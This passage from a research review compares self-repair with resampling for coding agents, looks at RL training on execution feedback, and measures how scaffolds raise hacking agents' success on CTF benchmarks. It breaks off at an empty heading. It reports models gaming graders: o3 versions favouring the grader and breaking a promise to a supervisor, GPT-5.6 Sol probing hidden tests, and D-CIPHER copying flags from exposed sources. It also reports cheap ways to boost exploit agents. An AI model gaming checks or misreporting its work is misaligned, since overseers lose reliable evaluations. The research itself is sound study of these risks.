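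This probably overestimates how much feedback improves on resampling. The researchers picked the best adviser for each model after seeing the results, which favours lucky pairings. Their unguided models could also see earlier attempts, as in Verma's placebo condition, so anchoring may have lowered the baseline. Even so, the pattern matches Olausson and colleagues' finding three years earlier that models often gain more from a better diagnosis than from their own.

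A model's ability to use a diagnosis also matters. In Cupiał and colleagues' data, results varied much more with the model that received the feedback than with the model that gave it. Similarly, McAndrews found that using a 1.5B model to write programs and a 3B model to repair them worked as well as using the 3B model for both.

### Tests that models write for themselves

All of these experiments gave the agent a reliable check. Outside a benchmark, an agent often has to write its own tests, so a failure may be due to an error in either the program or the test. Chen and colleagues found that self-written tests lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and they attributed the drop mainly to tests that rejected correct programs. On a set of 164 short problems, Claude's tests rejected 46% of its first programs, and about four in five of the rejected programs were correct.

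In resampling, a false alarm mostly leads to extra tries. It does more harm in self-repair, because an agent that acts on it changes a correct program to satisfy an incorrect test. Detailed messages often made this worse. After two rounds on a set of contest problems, Claude's score fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it was given the details of each failed test, but stayed at 55.8% when it was told only that a test had failed.

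False alarms matter less when most first attempts are wrong, because a rejection is then usually justified. On medium-difficulty contest problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 33.1% to 40.0% when it received pass-or-fail messages from its own tests. Chen and colleagues also tried showing the models a trace of the program's internal values as it ran, without telling them whether it passed any test. This mostly avoided the losses, but the gains were small. On the full set of contest problems, GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 47.6% and Claude from 55.8% to 56.4%.

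Newer models write much better tests. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) assigned test writing and code repair to separate agents. One agent read a bug report and wrote a test without seeing any attempted fix. The scaffold confirmed that the test failed on the faulty code and then froze the test. The other agent had up to five chances to revise its fix until the test passed. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software bugs.

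On Verified, GPT-5.6 fixed 81.5% of bugs at the first attempt. Revising against tests it wrote itself raised this to 85.7% (a self-correction rate of 23%), while revising against the benchmark's scoring tests raised it to 89.7% (a rate of 44%). On Pro, its own tests raised the score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the scoring tests raised it to 73.4%. GPT-5.6 could fix many more of its failures on Pro when a test revealed them, but its own tests rarely did, probably because bugs in Pro involve more separate behaviours and each self-written test concentrated on one.

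The same procedure lowered the score of a weaker model, Qwen-3.5-35B, from 61.2% to 57.3% on Verified when it used its own tests, but raised it to 65.3% when it used GPT-5.6's. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. After Qwen was trained to write better tests, using its own tests raised its score.

### Stronger models and the missing comparison

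Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured the value of feedback for stronger agents by taking execution away. They gave coding agents 200 bugs from two versions of SWE-bench. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, they could read and edit files but were told not to run tests and lacked the software that the projects needed. The average fix rate of two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, was only 1.25 percentage points higher when they could run code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without execution, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens.

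The results don't rule out a modest benefit from execution. Each comparison covered only 100 bugs, and Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the instruction. When the researchers blocked the commands, Claude Code fixed 63 of 100 bugs, against 67 with free execution. Agents that had memorised the published fixes would also have had little need to run anything. Lin and colleagues found that at most 24% of an agent's fixes were identical in the two conditions, so word-for-word recall is an unlikely explanation, but partial memory remains possible.

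Execution made little difference partly because the commercial agents needed so few corrections. They completed 54% to 66% of cases in a single edit. In 81% to 100% of the cases they failed, the final program had passed the checks the agent chose to run, so those checks gave it no sign of an error. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open-weight model, only 11% of failures passed the model's own checks. Its checks usually detected that the program was wrong, but the model could not fix it.

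The bottleneck therefore seems to move from repair to verification as models improve. Ray and Goyal's test of their feedback system on 15 programming tasks is a small example. The first program for each task passed the visible test, so the system had no failures to report, even though one program was wrong. Verification may be less of a limit in hacking, where success is usually easier to check. Hacking agents also often can't read the code of the system they attack, so they may depend more on execution than agents that fix public software.

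None of these recent experiments compares repair with resampling on a frontier model using equal compute. Lin and colleagues changed the agents' access to execution and let their compute use vary. Tao and colleagues compared up to five revisions with a first attempt, and state that their combined gain is not compute-matched. Arimbur ran no resampling condition for the Gemini models. Olausson and colleagues' work with GPT-4, a model more than three years old, is still the closest comparison.

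The small-model results can't fill this gap. If Verma's trend continued, seeing its failed program would not hurt a frontier model's performance, but that would not show that the error message helps. The tasks are also very different. Generating a fresh version of a twenty-line function takes about as much compute as repairing it, so resampling is a strong alternative to repair. Starting again on a program of several thousand lines means rewriting everything that already worked, and if the program has been acting on a target that can't be reset, a fresh start may not be possible.

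## Experiments that train models on execution feedback

A model that responds to an error message with a near-copy of its failed program may never have learned to respond differently. Developers can teach it to fix its mistakes through reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Training with only one try per task doesn't reward the model for understanding error messages. Fixing mistakes raises the reward when the model gets several tries, sees test results between them, and is scored on its last version.

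### Reward for the final version

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models with execution feedback on programming contest problems. The model wrote a program, and the training software ran it on a set of public tests. If any test failed, the model received the results along with its earlier programs and tried again, up to three tries in total. The software then ran the final program on a set of private tests and gave a reward of 1 if it passed everything, or −1 if it failed any. Replies without valid code incurred a small penalty.

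Public test results can reveal the expected answers, so the private tests were there to keep the model from earning its reward by copying those answers into its next program.

Gehring and colleagues then compared feedback with resampling on 165 new problems. Each model could write three programs per problem and submit one.

| Model | Solved by resampling | Solved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
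| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, feedback helped about as much as resampling (making a fresh attempt), which fits the results for models without special training in repair. After training, feedback helped much more, raising the 70B model's score by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points for resampling.

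Some of that gain came from practice on contest problems. When the researchers trained the 70B model on single tries without feedback, its score with feedback at test time rose from 27.5% to 32.9%, a little under half of the full improvement. The same training barely raised the 8B model's score, from 10.5% to 10.9%.

To check whether the trained models used the content of the feedback, the researchers replaced the real test output with output from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then fixed far fewer of their errors, and a single run was less likely to produce a correct program. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. The models still varied their programs when the feedback was useless, so training had taught them both to make larger changes and to choose those changes better. Output from the wrong problem can also mislead a model, so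 the drop in performance may overstate how much the real output helped.

The benefit shrank as the model was allowed more attempts. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, training raised the 70B model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made its programs less varied. This kind of training seems to help most when the model gets few attempts.

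### Recovery on longer tasks

Developers now also train models on tasks that take longer than writing short contest programs. An agent fixing a bug in a large project, for example, may take dozens of actions before it submits anything. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter software agent with a system that adds a corrective message to the conversation when the agent makes a malformed request. *T1* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a 122-billion-parameter model working at a Linux command line, where some actions are irreversible.

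In this kind of training, the agent can usually run code during an attempt, but the attempt ends once it submits its work, so it never gets to respond to the final verdict. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added that step for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. After a failed fix, their software restored the project to its original state and gave the model a second attempt, showing it the failed fix and the test output. Each attempt earned a reward only for its own result, so the model got no credit for a bad first fix when the second one worked.

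The experiment compared this recovery training with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each attempt at a bug is independent of the others, and tested the models on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Every model received feedback before its second attempt.

| Model | Fixed at first attempt | Fixed within two attempts | Share of first failures fixed at second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 28.2% | 35.8% | 10.6% |
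| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2% | 50.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary training | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, recovery training | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

When each model had two attempts, the original 4B model and the one with ordinary training did worse with feedback than with resampling, while the model with recovery training did better with feedback. Liufu and colleagues found that the failure information contributed to this gain, improving recovery beyond what extra retries in training achieved. They also found that seeing the test output helped more than seeing the failed fix alone.

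The advantage of recovery training did not keep growing with more attempts. The model with recovery training led the one with ordinary training by about 3 percentage points at the first attempt, 4.3 within two attempts and 3.4 within eleven, when it had fixed 70.7% of bugs against 67.3%. These scores also depend on a verifier that checks every attempt and reports what went wrong, which an agent relying on its own tests would not have.

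In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recover from failed attempts without resetting the machine. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on command-line tasks and saved the state of the machine after each failure, including any damage the agent had done. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from the saved state. The researchers told it that the attempt had failed but did not show it the hidden test results, so it had to find the problem itself. They first trained Qwen on about 6,000 of the successful recoveries, then used reinforcement learning on Qwen's own failures, with 16 separate recovery attempts from each saved state.

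The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. It also recovered more often than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in all five categories of error the researchers examined. This is closer to the situation of an agent that cannot reset its system and has to continue from the state its last mistake left. But the training depended on resets, since the researchers had to restore each failed state many times.

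### Better repair or a better model

Newer models have probably had far more practice at using execution feedback than the models in most repair experiments. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning for agents now uses about a million training environments, and that reinforcement learning generally uses more computing power than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If many of those environments reward useful responses to error messages, training should make such responses more common. Extra turns would then help a new model more than an old one with the same first-attempt score.

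Liufu and colleagues' results allow a rough test of that idea. In the first four rows of their table, models with higher first-attempt scores generally fix a larger share of their failures. The two that score near 28% fix about 11% of their failures, and the two that score near 40% fix about 16%. The model with recovery training fixes 19.0%, although its first-attempt score is almost the same as Qwen3.5-9B's. Recovery training therefore seems to add about 3 points beyond what general skill would predict. Ordinary training had already raised the 4B model's recovery rate by 4.1 points, so more than half of the total rise came without any practice on rejected fixes.

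This division is approximate because each model failed on a different set of bugs, and a stronger model's remaining failures tend to be harder. Ordinary training also includes test runs within each attempt, so part of its 4.1 points may come from repair skill.

The two effects are harder to separate in the ReTerm results. The trained model also gained 20 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest that does not test recovery from a broken machine. Learning from a much stronger model's work could have improved the trained model in many ways, and the headline gain on Terminal-Bench includes all of them.

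Repair skill may also transfer less well than general skill. Gehring and colleagues tested their trained 70B model on two sets of easier programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On HumanEval+, training raised its scores by 5.4 points both with resampling and with feedback, so the advantage of feedback over resampling stayed at 1.8 points. On MBPP+, that advantage grew only from 3.3 to 4.6 points. The 8B model's advantage from feedback grew more on both sets.

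Training can clearly make feedback more useful than resampling, at least for small and medium-sized open-weight models on tasks similar to those they were trained on. None of these experiments compared a frontier model with and without recovery training while keeping everything else the same, so we still don't know how much of a frontier agent's improvement over extra turns comes from such training.

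### Learning to satisfy the check

A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it in ways its developers did not intend. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games that contained loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for a more general tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model represents the grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

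The researchers, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI, separated the two motives by training two copies of the model on opposite claims about what the grader and users prefer. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the second on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses a given style 80% of the time when the grader prefers it, and the second uses it 30% of the time when users prefer it, the 50-point gap measures how much the model favours the grader's preference over users'.

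They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader more over both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

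Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time under the first set and 24% under the second. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

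The late version broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it had seen the documents, so the documents did not make it much less honest. Its behavior changed much more when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, which led it to keep its promise nearly every time. A developer who saw only that result could wrongly conclude that the model is honest.

The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. For a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they note that cheating and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model might work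 honestly because it expects that to score well.

The researchers did not compare o3 runs with and without multi-turn execution feedback, so the results do not show that it caused the trend. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the released o3 also had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to find the effect in another model, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reward-seeking may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning a model gets.

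### How training selects a habit

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common without anyone choosing to reward it, as long as the habit goes along with higher scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, and the trait does not otherwise change, then

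change in the trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to get higher rewards. Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about how the tests work, and those attempts pass 60% of the time while the others pass 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the trait's share rises by 10 percentage points, to 60%. After another round it reaches 69%. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, the equation accounted well for changes in a model's internal features over 20 training steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size of the change varied.

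Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a broader mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

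Training across many environments favors general habits over tricks that work in only one. If a developer spreads 1,000 training rounds evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in one of them gets 100 rounds of reinforcement, while a habit that works in all ten gets 1,000. With a hundred environments, the trick gets ten rounds and the habit still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the environments are varied enough.

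Reading error messages carefully is also a habit that works almost everywhere, so by the same argument, varied training should improve repair. The same training may also make an agent pay more attention to whatever produces the feedback. Højmark and colleagues recount that METR, in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model had used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

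How much this habit hurts someone misusing the agent depends on the verifier. If an agent writes a correct program on 20% of its tries and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, 83% of the accepted programs are correct. If the agent learns to get 20% of its wrong programs past the tests, that share falls to 56%. When the task is to break into a system, the agent has much less room to pass the check without doing the job.

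## Experiments that vary the tools and scaffolds of hacking agents

A hacking agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, and most published results don't separate their effects. Some studies hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold, which shows how much running, checking and retrying can raise the score.

Most of these studies use capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs), contest problems in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a file to find a secret string, the flag. Submitting the correct flag verifies that the solver succeeded. The studies repeatedly use three sets of puzzles. InterCode-CTF has 100 from a contest for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 from a university's annual competition, and Cybench has 40 from four professional-level contests.

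### Taking execution away

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google-led system in which several agents running the same model find security flaws and write exploits, the programs or commands that take advantage of those flaws. One agent keeps a written plan of the attack. Others check each proposed command, run it in an isolated environment and interpret the result. The planning agent then revises the plan. The system also has a code browser, security reference documents and a memory of lessons from earlier tasks.

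The researchers removed these parts one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. Besides Cybench, they tested the agent on BountyBench, which is based on flaws in real software, and CyberGym, in which the agent must write an input that reproduces a known flaw.

| Version | Cybench | BountyBench, exploiting flaws | BountyBench, finding flaws | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.1% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
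| No reference documents | 55.2% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| No command checks | 52.3% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 28.3% |
| No memory | 50.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| No code browser | 47.5% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 27.9% |
| No execution | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

Removing execution hurt performance far more than removing anything else. On Cybench, the system without execution scored only slightly above the 13.6% that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved when answering once with no tools. The effect was much smaller in ordinary bug fixing, where Lin and colleagues found that two commercial coding agents lost only 1.25 percentage points when they could not run code.

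The drop reflects more than the loss of debugging, though. An agent that can't run anything loses both its error messages and its ability to act, and many puzzles require running an attack to get the flag. To separate the two effects, a study would have to let the agent act while hiding the error output, as the placebo conditions in the code-repair experiments did. CyberGym offers a hint, because the agent can write the required input there without running it. The score fell by 55% on CyberGym, compared with 70% on Cybench.

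He and colleagues also varied the limit on exploitation rounds from 1 to 20 on Cybench. Gemini 3 Pro improved quickly and peaked at around 13 rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept improving until about 17 but peaked at a lower score. The stronger model made better use of each round, and extra rounds did not let the weaker one catch up because neither model improved after its peak.

Memory provides slower feedback, from one task to the next. On CyberGym, versions of the agent that kept adding lessons to memory improved as they worked through the tasks, while versions with a fixed memory or none levelled off early. A version that started with an empty memory gradually closed the gap with one that started with notes from security databases and human experts.

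### Repairing exploits that do not run

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested exploit repair separately from the rest of an attack. They collected 36 exploits that had failed with syntax errors and gave nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, the error messages and up to five tries to fix each exploit. On average, the models repaired 62% of them (another table in the paper gives 60%), and a successful repair took about 2.5 tries. GPT-OSS-120b repaired 81%, and the others repaired between 58% and 64%.

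A repair counted as successful if the exploit ran, even if it did nothing useful. Of the models' first drafts, 69% ran without syntax errors, but the score for achieving the intended effect was only 26%. In nearly half of the failed samples, the model had left out required parameters. The 62% figure therefore measures how often repairs made an exploit run. The rate at which they made the attack work is probably much lower.

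Yang and colleagues also compared complete hacking systems on 12 simulated web targets, using GPT-4o in every system and three runs per target. PentestGPT, which suggests steps for a person to carry out, succeeded in 14 of 36 runs (39%) when security experts carried them out. When an agent replaced the experts, it succeeded in 11 (31%), a surprisingly small drop. Two systems designed to be fully autonomous did much worse, succeeding in 3% and 6% of runs.

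A simple pipeline that worked through the stages of an attack in a fixed order also had a 31% success rate. This rose to 50% when it received the experts' list of weaknesses, to 53% with their filtered list, and to 67% with their decisions about what to attack next. GPT-4o's main problem was choosing the attack, and the error message from a badly chosen attack often gives little indication of what to try instead.

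### Five changes to one open model

Wei and colleagues asked how far someone with very little money could improve a hacking agent without any help from a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and a standard scaffold that allowed 20 rounds per attempt. After discarding ten broken InterCode puzzles, they set aside 54 for practice and 36 for testing. An adversary could change five things:

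- Attempts: the agent starts again from scratch after a failure.
- Rounds: each attempt can include more actions.
- Prompts: after a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what to stop doing and what to try, and the scaffold adds the note to the next attempt's instructions.
- Self-training: the adversary trains the model further on its own successful attempts at the practice puzzles.
- Workflow: the same model redesigns the scaffold's control program, and the adversary keeps the version that scores best on the practice puzzles.

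The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on a single attempt. The best strategy, limited to eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, raised that to over 81%. The computing cost less than $36.

Wei and colleagues rate prompt refinement the most dangerous of the five, but their failure counts show only a small advantage over plain retries. After ten tries, an average of 6.7 of the 36 puzzles remained unsolved with prompt refinement and 7.0 with plain retries. From the second try on, the gap was always less than one puzzle. Ten plain attempts therefore solved about 81% of the puzzles, which is nearly the whole improvement. This agrees with the results for small models on ordinary code, where seeing a failure helped little or no more than starting fresh.

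Adding rounds reduced failures, but by less each time. The average number of failures per attempt fell from 18.7 with 10 rounds to 16.2 with 20 and 15.1 with 30, and the gains stopped at 40. In one attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent produced the same output from the fifth round to the end.

The evidence on self-training is mixed. The model trained on just 33 successful attempts, and the paper's graphs show that a version trained for five passes over them did better on the test puzzles. But in the separate failure analysis, the average number of failures rose from 16.2 to 16.8. After ten passes, the agent got stuck repeating itself twice as often as before.

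Redesigning the workflow cut failures from 16.2 to 13.2, in large part because the agent wasted fewer attempts on clerical mistakes. It eliminated failures from badly formatted output, which had accounted for 2.9 of the original 16.2, and nearly eliminated repetition. Failures from running out of rounds rose from 7.3 to 9.4, so some puzzles that had failed on formatting probably failed for that reason instead.

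### What remains without a reset

An adversary can use repeated attempts and prompt refinement only if it can start fresh after each failure. Without a reset, it can still give the agent more rounds, use self-training or redesign the workflow. Self-training and workflow redesign require something to practise on, such as a copy of the target or a set of similar tasks.

Self-training used 7.1 of the eight budgeted hours, and each cycle of workflow redesign used about two. Eight hours is enough for 33 plain attempts of 20 rounds each. On a single attempt, the redesigned workflow solved about 63% of the test puzzles, compared with 55% for the original in the same failure analysis. Ten resets produced a much larger gain for an agent with no redesign.

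Even these single-attempt figures overstate how well the agent would do against targets that can't be reset. No puzzle locked an account or alerted a defender partway through, so a mistake during the attempt only used up a round.

Anyone who controls the scaffold can change four of the five things without the model's parameters. The fifth, self-training, requires either the parameters or a developer's fine-tuning service, which trains a closed model further on a customer's data. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Boyi Wei warns that offering such a service or allowing repeated queries greatly expands what an adversary can do.

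### Tasks that moved and tasks that did not

The 40% improvement came from high-school puzzles, most of which the model could already solve at least some of the time. On the harder sets, the same agent almost always failed. Increasing the rounds from 10 to 30 reduced its average failures from 194.9 to 193.2 out of 200 on NYU CTF, and from 38.0 to 37.5 out of 40 on Cybench.

The extra rounds did change how the agent failed, as many attempts that had ended too early now continued until they failed for another reason. On NYU CTF, failures from running out of rounds fell from 131.2 to 72.5, but those from badly formatted output rose from 14.3 to 60.5, and those from exceeding the amount of text the model can read rose from 13.4 to 31.5.

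Repeated attempts raised the scores on both hard sets, with diminishing returns, as expected if a few puzzles are within the model's reach and many are far beyond it. The averages do not show which puzzles the model had no chance of solving. Even a puzzle that it solves one time in a hundred would usually remain unsolved after ten attempts.

A better scaffold can sometimes raise a score from zero. When asked to find flaws in BountyBench software, Gemini 2.5 Pro found none of the listed flaws, either on its own or with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. With Co-RedTeam it found 12.5% of them, though only about one in seven of the flaws it reported was on the list. Co-RedTeam's code browser, reference documents and execution apparently gave the model needed information that plain retries would not have provided.

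Scaffolding therefore improved partly capable models without making them fully capable. For the 32-billion-parameter model, spending $36 raised success on easy puzzles from moderate to high, but about a fifth of them remained unsolved after ten tries. Co-RedTeam more than tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Cybench by adding execution, but still failed on 41% of the puzzles.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

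*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports a 95% success rate on InterCode-CTF with basic agents, compared with 29% and 72% in earlier work. One agent had ten attempts of up to ten steps each. Others reasoned before each action and had five attempts, and one of these also had a planning step. The earlier work used different models and attempt limits, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the agents' design.

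EnIGMA, from 2025, lets an agent use interactive programs such as a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the agent can inspect it. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared it with D-CIPHER, in which a planner delegates work to other agents. Both systems used the same three models and had three attempts per puzzle. EnIGMA solved 16.3% of a cleaned-up version of NYU CTF, and D-CIPHER solved 12.6%. On new puzzles from live contests, EnIGMA solved 7.2% and D-CIPHER solved 5.3%. The two systems differ in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that debuggers help, but D-CIPHER's team of agents did not outperform EnIGMA's single agent with better tools.

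*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five ways of organising agents while keeping the instructions, tools and budget per run the same. The test used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 on 20 small targets, each with one known flaw. A finding counted as confirmed only if a separate program verified that the attack worked.

| Design | Suspected flaws it tests | Confirmed | Cost per confirmed finding |
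|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Its first choice | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Three agents that vote | The winner, then the runner-up | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Single agent | Its list, in order | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Two branches under a planner | One per branch | 51.7% | $0.155 |
| Three independent agents | Three separate lists | 64.2% | $0.143 |

The results roughly follow the number of suspected flaws that each design can test. The central planner did worst because it relied on a single guess. The three independent agents did best without exchanging any information. They were in effect repeated samples of one agent, with a verifier to select the successful attempt. If their chances had been independent and equal to the single agent's average, they would have succeeded 88% of the time. Their actual success rate was lower, which is another sign that copies of a model fail on the same tasks.

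Resampling with three independent agents beat a single agent by 20 points when the agents could not see the target's source code, but by only 6.7 points when they could. Access to the code mattered more than any design change, raising the overall rate of confirmed findings from 32.7% to 67.0%. The choice of model mattered least, as all three models scored within about five points of each other.

The Cybench success rates that He and colleagues report for three Gemini models allow a direct comparison of scaffold gains and model gains.

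| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenHands | 16.3% | 31.5% | 45.2% |
| C-Agent, a basic execution loop | 18.2% | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| Co-RedTeam | 31.8% | 59.1% | 63.7% |

The strongest model scores 8 points higher than the weakest without a scaffold and 30 points higher in the basic loop. The loop therefore helps the stronger model more, which suggests that it doesn't mainly make up for a model's weakness. Co-RedTeam adds another 14 points for Flash, 27 for 2.5 Pro and 16 for 3 Pro, and 2.5 Pro in Co-RedTeam beats 3 Pro in the basic loop. Here, a good scaffold raised scores about as much as a new model generation did, although developers usually tune their own system more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

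Evidence from outside hacking is divided on whether this will last. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on a set of software bugs ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The narrower range is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. But the relative drop in failures from the worst scaffold to the best was also smaller, at 16% for the Opus models compared with 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

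In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder tasks the most capable Claude model gained the most from structured scaffolds. A multi-agent design outperformed a simple loop only in the Claude family.

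*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds that scaffolds differ in which tasks they solve as well as how many. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each have solved every task with the best scaffold for that task. Nobody can pick that scaffold in advance, but an attacker with a resettable target and a reliable verifier can try several.

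For many CTFs, an attacker now needs neither hacking skills nor a special scaffold, because a standard commercial coding agent provides a good enough feedback loop. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one such agent, Claude Code, solved every challenge it received in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stalled. Novices and fairly technical users had both failed some of the same challenges with 2025 chatbots. Both the models and the scaffolds had improved since then, so the result does not show how much the loop contributed.

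### Remembered and exposed answers

Solutions to old CTF puzzles are widely available online, which weakens the puzzles as evidence. A model may have seen the answer in training, and if so, more attempts give it more chances to reproduce it.

Lee and colleagues tested whether agents relied on prior knowledge of the puzzles by entering the agents in five live contests with unpublished puzzles. The agents solved 6.3% of those, compared with 14.4% of the NYU CTF puzzles. The two sets seem about equally hard, judging by the weights given to each event by CTFtime, a website that tracks these contests. But the weights are a crude measure, and the researchers could not separate memory from difficulty. They also told D-CIPHER, running on two of the models, not to use prior knowledge of the puzzles. Its solutions fell by 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360. The instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge",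 so it may have discouraged legitimate security knowledge too.

Giving an agent web access makes the problem worse. D-CIPHER's score on NYU CTF rose from 12.6% to 24.1% with a search tool, but the logs contained 71 cheating attempts, 63 of which involved copying a flag directly. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. Counting only flags would have suggested that the search tool nearly doubled the agent's hacking ability.

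Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the logs of six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 puzzles from four public sets. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. In 72.9% of cases, the log showed that the agent had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. In another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of evidence.

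Of that remainder, only 17 flags came from recall or an outside source, while 151 had been exposed, meaning that the agent could read them without carrying out the intended attack. The method counts an agent that recalls a published solution and carries it out as having made a real attack, so the 17 cases are a minimum for the influence of memory.

Memorised flags can't explain Co-RedTeam's drop from 59.1% to 17.5% without execution, because the model had the same memory in both conditions. Exposed flags could explain some of it, since an agent often has to run commands to come across one. Milner and colleagues found no adequate support for 31.0% of the flags recovered on Cybench, the highest share of the four sets. If the same share applied to Co-RedTeam, its score would fall to about 41%, still more than twice its score without execution. No such check exists for Wei and colleagues' results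 on InterCode, where ten attempts at an old public puzzle also give a model ten chances to recall someone else's solution.

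## Measurements at rising token budgets

Every agent in these experiments had a limit, such as 20 rounds of action, and a run that reached it counted as a failure. Evaluators can distinguish the agents that could not do the task from those that only needed longer by raising the limit and seeing whether the score rises. They usually set the limit as a token budget, the total text a model may read and write on one task.

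### How a budget sweep works

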